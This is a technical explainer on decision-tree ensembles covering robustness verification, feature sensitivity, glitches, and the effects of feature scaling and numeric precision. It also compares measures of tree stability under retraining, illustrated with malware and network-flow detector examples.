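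Another approach is to train ensembles that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) defines a restricted class, called large-spread ensembles, for which exact verification takes time O(N + m log m), where m is the number of trees and N reflects their total size. The restriction leaves less freedom in choosing the trees.

### Sensitivity to a few chosen features

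The checks so far start from one input and let all its features change a little. It can also be useful to consider every possible input and let only a few chosen features change, by any amount. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call a model sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can get different labels. The original malware tree is sensitive to imports, since a file with entropy 7.3 changes label between 12 and 13 imports. The two-tree detector is not, because its label depends only on whether entropy exceeds 6.8.

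Some flips matter more than others. In Ahmad and colleagues' example, a two-tree model recommends television shows using three numbers. Changing one number from 14 to 17 raises the predicted probability from 25% to 67%. Changing another from 6 to 8 lowers it from above 99.99% to below 0.01%. Their definition therefore includes a margin p: one input must have a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. A margin of 0.2 excludes the first change because 67% is below the required 70%.

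Checking whether a change to certain features can flip the prediction is easy for a single tree, but Ahmad and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard for ensembles, even when only one feature changes and the trees are only three splits deep. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, showed that it stays NP-hard for trees with a single split. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target k. Each number becomes a tree that outputs either that number or 0, depending on its own yes/no feature. One more tree outputs −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5, depending on the feature under test. Changing that feature flips the sign of the total only if the other trees' outputs add up to exactly k. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, the flip occurs when the trees for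 3 and 8 output their numbers and the tree for 5 outputs 0.

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, turns the problem into constraints on yes/no variables and rounds the leaf scores. Rounding can make it return a pair that falls slightly short of the requested margin, but can't make it miss a pair that meets the margin. On a 100-tree model, SensPB took about 20 minutes per feature on average, and some checks hit the one-hour limit, while Veritas found no solution in an hour. The comparison somewhat favors SensPB, which could stop at the first pair that met the margin, whereas Veritas had to look for the largest possible difference.

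Varshney and colleagues returned to the mixed-integer formulation, with a copy of every variable for each of the two inputs. Their main speed-up comes from leaves that the chosen features cannot affect. Both inputs must have the same values for these leaves, so the solver can cancel them out. On models with 4 to 800 trees, their tool, SViM, was about five times as fast as SensPB and finished all 1,290 checks, while SensPB ran out of time on 205.

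Such searches can return pairs unlike any real data. For a digit classifier, one pair consisted of two meaningless blobs, which the model labelled 3 and 8. To reduce this problem, SViM favours values that are common in the data and avoids boxes that contain no data points, which cut the average distance between the pairs and the data from 0.57 to 0.17. A realistic pair is much better evidence of a weakness that someone could encounter in practice.

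*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions where the sensitivity occurs, because how widespread it is can't be judged from a single pair of inputs. The thresholds divide the input space into a finite grid, and a region counts as sensitive if moving the chosen feature across a limited number of thresholds changes the score by more than a set gap. In the paper's example, two features with two thresholds each make nine regions. With one crossing allowed and a gap of 80, two regions are sensitive, with scores of −15 and 70.

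The tool XCount estimates the number of sensitive regions to within a chosen error and confidence level. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, it solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, compared with 721 for the next best method. It finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, so it is not yet practical for large malware detectors. In a test on census data, models with stronger L1 regularisation, a penalty on large leaf scores, had fewer sensitive regions and almost the same accuracy. The count treats a region with no real records the same as one with many, so two models with the same count could affect different numbers of people or files.

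### Glitches

Any classifier that predicts more than one label must change its prediction somewhere, so a flip between two similar inputs isn't always a mistake. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more suspicious pattern, in which the prediction changes and then changes back as one feature increases. In its example, a university's model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

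Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in only one feature, with x between the other two. The model's output at x must be either higher than at both of the others or lower than at both. The size of the glitch is

α = the smaller of the two jumps in output / the distance between x⁻ and x⁺

so it is larger when the output swings further within a narrower range. Suppose a file scores −1 at entropy 7.19, 1 at 7.22 and −1 at 7.26. Both jumps are 2 and the range is 0.07, so α is about 29. A tree ensemble needs at least two thresholds on the same feature to produce a glitch. The original malware tree, with one threshold per feature, can't have one, but ensembles with hundreds of trees often have many thresholds close together.

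Chandra and colleagues compared model behaviour with the training data to see whether glitches identify real anomalies better than ordinary flips do. They call a flip near a test point anticipated if training records close to that point also have different labels. In a model for recognising handwritten digits, they found 2,352 flips near the sampled test points, nearly all of them anticipated, and no glitches. In a web spam detector, they found 125 flips, only 10 of them anticipated, and 72 glitches. Glitches can also be anticipated, when the training data show the same reversal, so a glitch is worth investigating but isn't necessarily an error.

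Their most striking case is a model that uses images of breast cells to estimate the risk that a lump is malignant. As one measure of irregular cell shape increased slightly, with the other 31 features fixed, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. How much harm the anomaly could do depends on how often real patients have that combination of the other 31 values, which the researchers don't establish.

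Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even for trees four splits deep. Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, searches for glitches using a mixed-integer program with three copies of the variables, one for each input in the glitch. With it, they found glitches in almost every model they examined. They suspect that most glitches arise where training data are sparse, but have not tested this.

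## What missing feature normalisation does and does not change

Many learning methods need normalised features because they combine values from different features. With raw measurements, a nearest-neighbour classifier would compare two files almost entirely by their number of imports, which can differ by hundreds, and hardly at all by their entropy, which never exceeds 8. An ordinary split in a tree compares one feature with one threshold, so the scale of the other features doesn't affect it.

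The two most common kinds of normalisation are min-max scaling and standardisation:

min-max: scaled value = (x − min) / (max − min)

standardisation: scaled value = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Min-max scaling and standardisation both subtract one constant and divide by another, so they keep the values in order and shift the midpoint between two values to match. Google's *Exact splitter for binary classification with numerical features* explains that a tree learner sorts a feature's values and tries the threshold halfway between each pair of neighbours. Between 8.5 and 8.7 it tries 8.6, and if the feature is divided by 10, it tries 0.86 between 0.85 and 0.87. The same records fall on each side, so the learner chooses the same split at the root and at every node below it. The new tree also gives every new record the same label as the old one, as long as the record is scaled with the same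 constants.

Skipping normalisation therefore doesn't cause the instability under retraining described earlier, and normalising doesn't remove it, because changing a feature's units doesn't change the record counts that make two splits nearly tie.

### Small differences in practice

Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, compared 12 scaling methods and no scaling, using 14 learning algorithms on 16 datasets. They trained each model with default settings on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. The accuracies below are for a dataset of 13,611 dry beans of seven varieties.

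| Model | Raw features | Standardised features |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 71.13% | 92.16% |
| Neural network | 29.80% | 93.27% |
| Support vector machine | 58.03% | 92.63% |
| Random forest | 92.38% | 92.26% |
| LightGBM | 92.75% | 92.63% |

The first three models are nearly useless or much weaker without scaling. For the random forest, the difference is five beans out of 4,084.

In the same experiments, the accuracy of single CART trees also shifted slightly. On a dataset of rice grains, it ranged from 88.01% to 88.28%, a difference of three grains out of 1,143. The lowest accuracy came from a quantile transformation, which is not linear. Min-max scaling and division by the maximum are both linear and in theory should agree exactly, but they also differed by one grain. Accuracy can also hide changes, because a newly misclassified grain cancels out a newly correct one.

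In *Decision tree results sometimes different with scaled data* (2019), scikit-learn user Geoffrey Bolmier reports 10,000 runs on the iris dataset. Each run trained one tree on raw measurements and one on standardised ones. In 12.22% of the runs, the two trees disagreed on at least one of the 50 test flowers, usually only one or two. Developers on the mailing list suggested several causes, including ties between equally good splits and the use of midpoints as thresholds, but nobody tested them. Midpoints can't be the whole explanation, since standardising moves them along with the data.

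Rounding could explain at least some of these cases. The iris measurements come in steps of 0.1 cm, so a test flower can lie exactly on a threshold. Suppose the training flowers on either side of a split have petals 1.6 and 1.8 cm wide. The threshold is then 1.7, and a test flower with 1.7 cm petals should go left. But the computer stores numbers with limited precision, and its stored 1.7 is about 0.00000006 larger than the midpoint of its stored 1.6 and 1.8, so the flower goes right. Standardised values round differently and may send it left. Test values are more likely to fall on a threshold when the features are measurements with few decimal places or whole-number counts, such as the number of imports.

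### Rescaling that changes the gaps between values

A logarithm keeps values in order but moves the halfway point between them, where the tree places its threshold. Suppose the largest benign flow at a node has 100 bytes and the smallest attack flow has 10,000. On the raw scale, the threshold is 5,050 bytes. On a base-10 log scale the values are 2 and 4, so the threshold is 3, which corresponds to 1,000 bytes. Both trees divide the training flows identically, but the raw-scale tree labels a new flow of 3,000 bytes benign and the log-scale tree labels it an attack. Nothing in the training data favours either answer. The trees can disagree only on new values that fall in the gap between the training values, so the difference matters most where the data are sparse.

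Random thresholds depend more strongly on the scale. scikit-learn has an option that draws one random threshold per feature, instead of trying every threshold, and keeps the best. The draw is uniform between the feature's smallest and largest values at the node (scikit-learn's *sklearn/tree/_splitter.pyx*). If flows range from 100 to 10,000 bytes, a threshold drawn on the raw scale falls below 1,000 only 9% of the time, compared with half the time on a log scale. If most of the flows are small, the raw scale will often produce a split that barely divides them. Min-max scaling and standardisation don't change these probabilities, because they stretch the whole range evenly.

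Normalisation can change how a tree orders records when a split tests a combination of features. The scikit-learn manual suggests reducing the number of features before growing a tree, for example with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with weighted sums that capture as much of the variation as possible. The weights depend on the features' units. Suppose entropy has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the number of imports has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, and the two tend to rise together. On raw data, the first sum is almost entirely the number of imports, so a file with entropy 6 and 130 imports ranks above one with entropy 7.5 and 80 imports. On standardised data, PCA weights the two features equally, so the first file scores 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 and the second scores 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, which reverses their order. Normalisation can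 therefore change which training records fall on each side of a split on this sum, and everything below that split may change too.

Binning, which boosting libraries use for speed, can also depend on the scale. If a library puts about the same number of records in each bin, rescaling leaves the same records together. By contrast, with 256 bins of equal width between 0 and 1,000,000 bytes, all flows under about 3,900 bytes would share one bin, and no split could separate them.

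Results from Pinheiro and colleagues suggest that normalisation still has small effects on LightGBM. On all seven of their datasets with numerical outcomes, dividing each feature by its maximum left LightGBM's error the same to four decimal places, while standardising changed it slightly. The likely cause is that LightGBM treats zero specially when it sets the edges of its bins, since division leaves zero where it is and standardising moves it to the feature's mean.

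### Limits of stored numbers

Tree libraries often store feature values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. According to their documentation, all scikit-learn decision trees do so internally, and XGBoost converts all data to this format. Above 16,777,216 (2^24), the format cannot represent every whole number. Flows of 16,777,216 and 16,777,217 bytes therefore become the same value, and no threshold can separate them.

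Unix timestamps, which count the seconds since 1970, are a more serious case for network data. They are now around 1.8 billion, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point values are 128 seconds apart. A day of connections therefore has only 675 distinct times, and a tree can't learn that an attack began within a particular minute. Normalisation does help here if it comes before the conversion to 32 bits. Counting seconds from the start of the day instead of from 1970 keeps every second distinct. Rescaling after the conversion doesn't help because the differences are already gone.

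Very small feature values cause a different problem. scikit-learn treats a feature as constant at a node, and doesn't split on it, if its largest and smallest values there differ by no more than 0.0000001, a tolerance set in *sklearn/tree/_partitioner.pxd*. A user report about an older version, republished as Lightrun's *Numerical instability with small feature values*, fits this rule. The user multiplied all the iris measurements by 0.00000001 and trained a random forest of 500 trees. Its accuracy was 28%, no better than guessing among the three species, and every feature had an importance of zero. After min-max scaling, the same forest reached 92%. The longest petals are less than 7 cm, so the multiplication put every feature's range below the tolerance and the trees couldn't split on any of them. A security feature could have this problem if it records, say, tiny time differences in seconds.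 Expressing them in microseconds would fix it.

XGBoost has a similar limit, but it applies to the outcome being predicted rather than the features. Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026), in *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, used a program to search for formulas that XGBoost learns badly and another method learns well. It found simple formulas whose outcomes varied by less than 0.0001, for which XGBoost predicted the same number for every record. XGBoost rejects any split that improves its score by 0.000001 or less, even if the user has set the minimum improvement to zero, and every split fails that test when outcomes are this small. Normalising the outcome solved the problem. The researchers did not see the effect in LightGBM or in scikit-learn's trees and forests, and XGBoost's developers are working on a correction. The limit shouldn't affect a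 malware detector, because its outcomes are labels of 0 and 1 whatever the units of its features.

### Models moved to other software

A team may train a detector in one program and run it in another, and the two may round numbers differently. A rounding difference in the seventh digit changes a linear model's output by a similarly small amount, but it can send a record down a different branch of a tree. This is an input perturbation in the sense used earlier, though an extremely small and unintended one.

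tidypredict's *Float precision at split boundaries* gives an example from a package that translates tree models into formulas for the language R or for databases. A training value of 6.226 became 6.2259998 in 32-bit storage, and the model used that number as a threshold. The original model converts a new value of 6.226 in the same way, finds that it equals the threshold, and sends it left. A database that keeps more digits finds that 6.226 is greater than 6.2259998 and sends it right. tidypredict advises users to check that the two versions agree, and to use the original software if they need perfect agreement.

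XGBoost's documentation similarly warns that anyone who reimplements a model saved as text has to convert the inputs and stored thresholds to 32 bits and do the arithmetic in 32 bits. LightGBM, by contrast, uses 64-bit numbers, and its thresholds may lose digits when users convert its models to ONNX, a common format for moving models between systems. The developer xadupre (2025) confirmed in reply to a bug report that values very close to a threshold may then follow a different path, and recommended a newer version of the format.

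Adding a scaling step can make conversion from scikit-learn to ONNX less reliable. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* describes an example deliberately built to fail, which standardises ten whole-number features and passes them to a tree that predicts a number. After conversion, some predictions differed from the original by as much as 191, because scikit-learn scaled the features in 64-bit arithmetic and ONNX in 32-bit. Once both used the same types of number at every step, the largest difference was 0.00002. Without the scaler the problem should not have arisen, since whole numbers of this size and the midpoints between them fit exactly into 32 bits. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* adds that the converted scaler multiplies by 1/y instead of dividing by y, which can also give a slightly different result.

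Most records are far enough from every threshold that none of this matters. A large ensemble has thousands of thresholds, so one of its trees may well send a record down the wrong branch, but a single tree usually contributes little to the total score.

### Scaling during training but not during use

Training a tree on scaled features and then giving it raw ones does much more damage. The malware tree from the previous section labels a file malware if its entropy is above 7.2 and it has at most 12 imports. If the team had min-max scaled the training data, with entropy ranging from 0 to 8 and imports from 0 to 1,000, the thresholds would be 0.9 and 0.012.

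If the deployed program leaves out the scaling step and passes in a malicious file with entropy 7.3 and 4 imports, the tree correctly places the entropy above 0.9. But 4 is also above 0.012, so the tree sends the file to the leaf for files with many imports and labels it benign. Every file with at least one import gets this label, because the tree also labels files with an entropy of 0.9 or less benign. Passing scaled values to a tree learned from raw ones makes it label every file benign, because no scaled entropy exceeds 1 and the tree's entropy threshold is 7.2.

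Neither mistake produces an error message, because the inputs are still valid numbers. Accuracy can also stay high, since a detector that calls every file benign is right 99% of the time if 99 of every 100 files are benign. The team would notice the problem only by checking how many malicious files the detector catches, or by comparing its outputs with those from training.

A less obvious version occurs when the program scales the inputs but recalculates the scaling from each new batch of data. Suppose the training flows ranged from 0 to 100,000 bytes and the tree has a threshold of 0.5, which means 50,000 bytes. The next batch includes one flow of 10,000,000 bytes. A refitted min-max scaler now divides by 10,000,000, so 0.5 means 5,000,000 bytes. A flow of 60,000 bytes, which used to scale to 0.6 and go right, now scales to 0.006 and goes left, as does every flow in the batch except the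 largest. Anyone who can send traffic through the monitored network can cause this by sending one such flow.

Refitting a standardisation can also move a threshold a long way. If 10,000 flows have a mean and standard deviation of 20,000 bytes, a threshold one standard deviation above the mean is at 40,000 bytes. Adding the 10,000,000-byte flow raises the mean to about 21,000 and the standard deviation to about 102,000, so the threshold moves to about 123,000 bytes. Scaling by the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) would hardly change, because one extreme value has little effect on either.

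The remedy is to calculate the scaling once, from the training data, and save it with the model. In their experiments, Pinheiro and colleagues fitted each scaler to the training records and applied it unchanged to the test records. A team using an ordinary tree can also avoid the problem by not scaling, since linear scaling has almost no benefit for such a tree.

### How the scale defines a small change

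Scaling doesn't change which label a tree gives to a file, but it does change how far that file appears to be from another label. For the file with entropy 7.3 and 4 imports, the nearest benign leaf on the raw scale was the one for low entropy. Dividing the features by their ranges of 8 and 1,000 changes the distances:

| Change to the file | Raw distance | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lower entropy from 7.3 to 7.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 8 = 0.0125 |
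| Raise imports from 4 to 13 | 9 | 9 / 1,000 = 0.009 |

After scaling, the nearest leaf with a different label is the one for files with many imports. A perturbation budget of 0.01 per feature on the scaled data allows nine extra imports but not the reduction in entropy. A budget of 0.1 on the raw data allows the reduction in entropy but not the extra imports. The tree and the file are the same in both cases, so a claim that a detector withstands changes of a certain size means little without the units.

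Researchers who test trees often scale every feature to the range from 0 to 1 and then apply one budget to all of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) do this in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, which presents a method for growing trees that are harder to fool. They note that the rescaling is irrelevant to the model's performance, which is true for ordinary trees. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, they used a budget of 0.3, which allows the same change in brightness for every pixel. For the malware tree, the same budget would allow a change of 2.4 units of entropy, or 300 imports.

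With their method, the scale also affects which tree the learner grows. The learner scores each split using the worst case for training records within epsilon of the threshold, because a small change could push them to either side. If imports range up to 1,000 and epsilon is 0.01, this applies to records within 10 imports of the threshold. For a threshold of 12, those are the files with 2 to 22 imports. If the data also include one program with 5,000 imports, the same epsilon covers 50 imports, and the worst case applies to every file with up to 62. The learner may then split on a different feature. The change of scale would not affect an ordinary learner.

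Dividing by the range is convenient, but the range doesn't measure how easy a feature is to change. Adding nine unused imports may take a malware author a few minutes, while lowering a packed file's entropy may take more work or less, depending on how the file is built. For accidental errors, each feature's typical measurement error is a more natural unit. For deliberate changes, the budget should reflect how much effort each change takes the attacker. It may also need to differ by direction, since a program can easily gain imports it never uses but can't lose those it needs to run.

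## Measuring how much a learned tree changes

A tree relearned from slightly different data can differ from the old one in its labels, its leaves or its splits. Researchers have measures for each, and two trees can look identical on one measure and almost unrelated on another.

### Comparing labels

Semantic stability compares only the labels that two trees assign. Turney defines the agreement of two trees as the probability that they give the same label to a randomly drawn record. A learner's stability is the expected agreement between trees it learns from two samples of the same process. The records need no true labels, so a team can estimate agreement by running unlabelled files through both trees and measuring how often the labels match. The measure works for any classifier, so it can also show whether a neural network is more stable than a tree.

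In the flow example, the one-split trees on A and B give the same label to 69 of the 100 flows, an agreement of 0.69. Turney prefers to sample records evenly from all possible combinations of feature values, whether or not they occur in the data. The trees agree on two of the four combinations of A and B, so the agreement falls to 0.5.

Turney does this because correlated features hide differences between rules. If A and B nearly always had the same value in real traffic, the two trees would agree on almost every flow and would start to disagree only when the correlation broke. He illustrates this with the philosopher who defined a person as a featherless biped, until a pupil brought in a plucked chicken.

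For a deployed detector, measuring how often two trees agree on recent real files shows how many verdicts would change. Comparing them on records drawn evenly from the feature space shows how much their rules differ, but with 2,568 features, nearly all of those records would describe files that can't exist.

Agreement also looks high when one class is rare. If two detectors each flag 1% of files, independently of each other, they agree on 98% of all files, but both flag only about one in 200 of the files that at least one of them flags. It helps to report agreement on the flagged files separately.

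### Comparing leaves

Region stability, which Dwyer and Holte introduced, is the probability that two trees send a random record to equivalent leaves. Two leaves are equivalent if they give the same label and their paths contain the same tests, in any order.

Dwyer and Holte use two small trees to show that trees can differ in structure and still agree on every record. The first tree tests whether x is at most 5 and, if it isn't, whether y is at most 3. The second tests y first, and tests x only if y is above 3. Both trees give one label to records with x above 5 and y above 3, and the other label to everything else.

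| Record | Leaf in the first tree | Leaf in the second tree | Same label | Equivalent leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1 | x ≤ 5 | y ≤ 3 | yes | no |
| x = 6, y = 4 | x > 5, y > 3 | y > 3, x > 5 | yes | yes |
| x = 9, y = 2 | x > 5, y ≤ 3 | y ≤ 3 | yes | no |
| x = 8, y = 8 | x > 5, y > 3 | y > 3, x > 5 | yes | yes |

The trees score 4/4 on agreement and 2/4 on region stability. Region stability can never exceed agreement, because equivalent leaves always give the same label. Here the two trees compute the same function, but region stability counts half the records as unstable. Someone who reads the trees as explanations may want that lower score, since the trees give different reasons for labelling the record at x = 1, y = 1.

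Region stability takes account of shared leaves anywhere in the tree. Two older measures give the lowest possible score whenever the roots differ, even if the trees are otherwise nearly the same. The lymphography trees learned from 106 and 107 patients have different roots but share one complete path. If 5 of 100 test patients followed that path in both trees, region stability would be 0.05.

C4.5 places thresholds on numerical features only at values that occur in the training data, so trees learned from slightly different samples may be unable to have identical thresholds. Dwyer and Holte therefore treat two thresholds as equal if they differ by no more than a chosen percentage of the feature's range. At a tolerance of 5%, for example, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.55 count as equal on a feature that runs from 0 to 1. They computed their results at tolerances of 0, 5 and 10%.

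A tolerance set as a fraction of a feature's range can be too generous. If the number of imports runs from 0 to 1,000, thresholds of 12 and 60 count as equal under a 5% tolerance, although many files may have between 12 and 60 imports.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Region compatibility based stability assessment for decision trees*, compare the records in each leaf instead of the tests that lead to it. A leaf counts as shared if the other tree has a leaf with exactly the same records, so "feature 1 equals 2" and "feature 3 equals a" describe the same region if they pick out the same records. The score therefore depends on which records the team uses, and a leaf that gains or loses a single record counts as entirely different. Wang and colleagues also propose a measure called region compatibility to compare trees that have no leaf in common.

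### Comparing splits and paths

The simplest structural measures compare the features two trees use. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* gives each feature in a tree a weight, the sum of 1/depth over its splits, so a root split counts 1 and a split just below it counts 1/2. The similarity of two trees is the sum of each feature's smaller weight divided by the sum of each feature's larger weight. In Dwyer and Holte's pair of trees, feature x has weights 1 and 1/2 and feature y has weights 1/2 and 1, so the similarity is (1/2 + 1/2) / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

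This measure ignores thresholds. Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) find in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* that most earlier tree distances do too, and that distances weighted by depth also penalise trees that differ only in the order of their splits.

*Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* (Hara and Yoshida, 2023) measures the distance between two trees by counting the nodes outside the part they share at the top. The comparison starts at the two roots. If the tests match, it moves down to both pairs of children and repeats. If they don't match, it stops there and counts every node from that point down in both trees. Two leaves with different labels add 2. Dividing the total by 2^(B+2) − 2, the largest possible distance between trees of depth B, gives a value from 0 to 1.

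Dwyer and Holte's trees have different roots and five nodes each, so the distance is 10 out of a possible 14, or 0.71, even though the trees always give the same label. Hara and Yoshida consider this an advantage, because a reader can't easily tell that two differently built trees are equivalent. Moving a root threshold slightly also makes everything below it count as changed. Hara and Yoshida reduce this effect in their experiments by allowing only 500 evenly spaced thresholds per feature.

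*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* compares whole root-to-leaf paths. A path allows a range of values for each feature and ends in a label. For numerical features, the distance between paths p and q is

d(p, q) = Σ ( |u_p − u_q| + |l_p − l_q| ) / ( 2 × (u − l) ) + λ × [1 if the labels differ, 0 if not]

where l_p and u_p are the lowest and highest values of a feature that path p allows, l and u are the ends of the feature's full range, and the sum runs over the features. A categorical feature adds the share of its categories that only one of the paths allows. The number λ sets the cost of a different label. Setting it to twice the maximum depth gives labels and ranges equal weight.

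An optimisation step then pairs the paths of the two trees to minimise the total distance. If one tree has more paths, each unpaired path adds a penalty that grows with the share of the feature ranges it covers. This is a standard matching problem, so a computer can solve it quickly.

Suppose x and y in Dwyer and Holte's example both run from 0 to 10. The path "x > 5, y > 3" occurs in both trees and adds nothing to the distance. The path "x ≤ 5" pairs with "y > 3, x ≤ 5", and their lowest y values of 0 and 3 add 3/20 = 0.15. The path "x > 5, y ≤ 3" pairs with "y ≤ 3", and their lowest x values of 5 and 0 add 5/20 = 0.25. The total distance is 0.40. With λ = 4, the upper bound for trees of depth 2 is 2² × (4 + λ) = 32, so the scaled distance is 0.40/32 = 1.25%.

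Trees with the same set of paths have a distance of zero, even if their splits are in a different order. These two trees divide the same regions into different paths, so their distance is small but not zero.

The table also includes a second pair of trees, each with a single split, one at age 39 and the other at age 41. I calculated the pair's agreement and region stability on the eight drivers.

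| Measure | Splits in a different order | Age 39 or age 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (1 = identical) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Region stability, no tolerance (1 = identical) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Region stability, 5% tolerance (1 = identical) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Weighted feature overlap (1 = identical) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Node distance, scaled (0 = identical) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Path distance, scaled (0 = identical) | 0.013 | 0.006 |

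By node distance, moving the age threshold by two years is the largest change possible, whereas path distance barely registers it.

Scaled path distances can be small even between very different trees, because the upper bound is so high. In an example with sarcoma patients, CART learned a tree of depth 4 with five features from half the data, and a tree of depth 2 with two features from all of it. These trees were only 11.21% apart. For comparison, two trees that differed in one threshold, by about 7% of its range, were 0.18% apart.

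Path distance also does not account for where the records lie. If flows range up to 10,000,000 bytes, thresholds of 100 and 5,000 bytes differ by 0.05% of the range, but most flows may fall between them.

### Average sensitivity

These measures compare two given trees. Average sensitivity turns a tree distance into a property of a learner on a dataset. Hara and Yoshida define it as the average distance between the tree learned from all n records and the trees learned after removing each record in turn:

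average sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ d( tree from all records, tree from all records except i )

With the overlap between A and B assumed earlier, 16 of the 100 flows fall on the right side of the split on A and the wrong side of the split on B. Removing any one of these makes B the root, while removing any of the other 84 keeps A there. If the learner stops after one split, two trees with different roots are 6 nodes apart, so the average sensitivity is 0.16 × 6 = 0.96 nodes, or 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1.

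Some learners make random choices, so the same data can produce different trees. For these learners, Hara and Yoshida use the earth mover's distance to compare the probability distributions over trees before and after the removal. This is the smallest average distance between paired trees, over all ways of pairing the "before" trees with the "after" trees in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose a learner picks tree A or tree B, which are 6 nodes apart, with equal chances, and removing a record changes the chances to 40% and 60%. The earth mover's distance is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 nodes, because 10% of the probability has to move from A to B. But independent runs before and after the removal produce different trees half the time, so the average distance between them is 3 nodes. A user who retrains once could therefore see a different tree even if the learner has low sensitivity.

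To address this, Hara and Yoshida also define a version in which the learner uses the same random numbers before and after the removal, and the distance is averaged over many sets of random numbers. This average is never lower than the earth mover's version, because matching runs by their random numbers is only one of the possible pairings.

### A measuring procedure

A team first holds out a fixed set of test records. It then learns a reference tree from the full training data and chooses how to perturb that data.

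| Perturbation | What the team does | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one record | Relearn without it, and repeat for all records or a random sample of them | A single lost or withdrawn record |
| Remove a percentage | Relearn without a random 1%, 10% or 30% | A gap in data collection |
| Resample | Draw as many records as before, with replacement, as a random forest does for each tree | A new sample from the same process |
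| Add noise to features | Shift training values by a typical measurement error and keep the labels | Faulty sensors or logs |

The noise goes into the training records only, because in the test records it would be an input perturbation.

The team should fix the random seed first, because even a learner that seems deterministic can use random numbers. For example, scikit-learn shuffles the features at every split, so without a fixed seed it may break an exact tie differently on the same data. With a fixed seed, the differences between trees come from changes in the data.

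Next, the team repeats the procedure with varied seeds and, as a baseline, relearns from the unchanged data with varied seeds. If the seed alone changes 4% of the labels, and the seed and the perturbation together change 4.5%, most of the instability comes from the seed. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* ran each learner with 20 seeds, but the seed also affected which records the learner used, so its results combine the two effects.

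For each test record, the team calculates the share of relearned trees that give it a different label from the reference tree. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) reports both the mean of these shares and the maximum, which is the share for the most ambiguous record. With the 100 flows as test records, A and B label 31 of them differently. Each of those 31 changes label in 16 of the 100 removals and the rest never change, so the mean is 0.05 and the maximum is 0.16. The mean alone would understate how unreliable the labels of those 31 flows are.

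If anyone will read the tree, a report should include at least one structural measure with these figures. *Beyond Point Prediction*, for example, reports a distance between predictions and a distance between the features used for splits. The report should also include accuracy, because a learner that labels every file benign is perfectly stable but detects no malware. High accuracy also limits disagreement, because two trees that each misclassify 1% of the test records can disagree on at most 2% of them.

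The number of repetitions determines how precise the estimate is. Turney shows that the standard deviation of an estimated stability is at most 0.5/√m after m repetitions, or 5 percentage points after 100. Adding test records requires little extra work, and using 10,000 reduces the error in the measured agreement between one pair of trees to at most 0.5 percentage points.

Edelhertz and colleagues tested 500 single-record removals and repeated each larger perturbation 200 times. Random samples like these can miss rare but influential records. If 3 in every 1,000 records change the tree when removed, 100 random removals miss all of them about 74% of the time. Someone who chose the records deliberately might therefore change the tree by more than the reported maximum.

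### Why the perturbation matters

A stability score means little without a description of how the data were changed. In tests by Edelhertz and colleagues, the same decision tree learner had a mean instability of 0.002 when they removed one record and 0.317 when they resampled the data. They call removing one record an arbitrary choice.

No simple formula converts one score into another. Hara and Yoshida note that the average sensitivity for removing k records is at most k times the average sensitivity for removing one. For the flows, this limit would be 9.6 nodes for 10 records, which is uninformative because two one-split trees can differ by at most 6 nodes.

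Turney's procedure splits the data into two random halves, learns a tree from each, tests each tree's accuracy on the other half, and repeats. Because each tree is learned from only half the data, and smaller samples usually give less stable trees, the result probably understates the stability of a tree learned from all the data.

Different perturbations can also require different remedies. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) treats deleted, corrupted and missing data as separate cases, and uses one kind of averaging to prove a guarantee for deletion and another for corruption.

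The limit for counting predictions as agreeing also affects the score. Trees that predict numbers rarely give exactly the same output, so a study has to decide how close their predictions must be. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* counts 20 trees as agreeing on a record if the spread of their predictions is less than 35% of the spread in the data. With its better settings, the trees agreed on 13.7% of records. Raising the limit to 100% increased that to 65.8%.

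## Learning a single tree that changes less

A greedy learner always takes the best-scoring split, however narrow its lead, so its tree changes whenever the top two splits are nearly tied and swap ranks. If the learner treated such splits as nearly equal, its tree would change less.

### Picking splits by chance

Hara and Yoshida built such a learner. It picks each split at random but makes better splits more likely. At each node it does the following:

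1. It scores every candidate split by the number of training records that the best tree starting with that split would classify correctly.
2. It picks one split, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score).
3. It divides the records and repeats the process on each side, until the tree reaches its maximum depth or at most one record is left.

The number λ controls how strongly the learner favours high scores:

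λ = 2 log|Ω| / (ε × best score)

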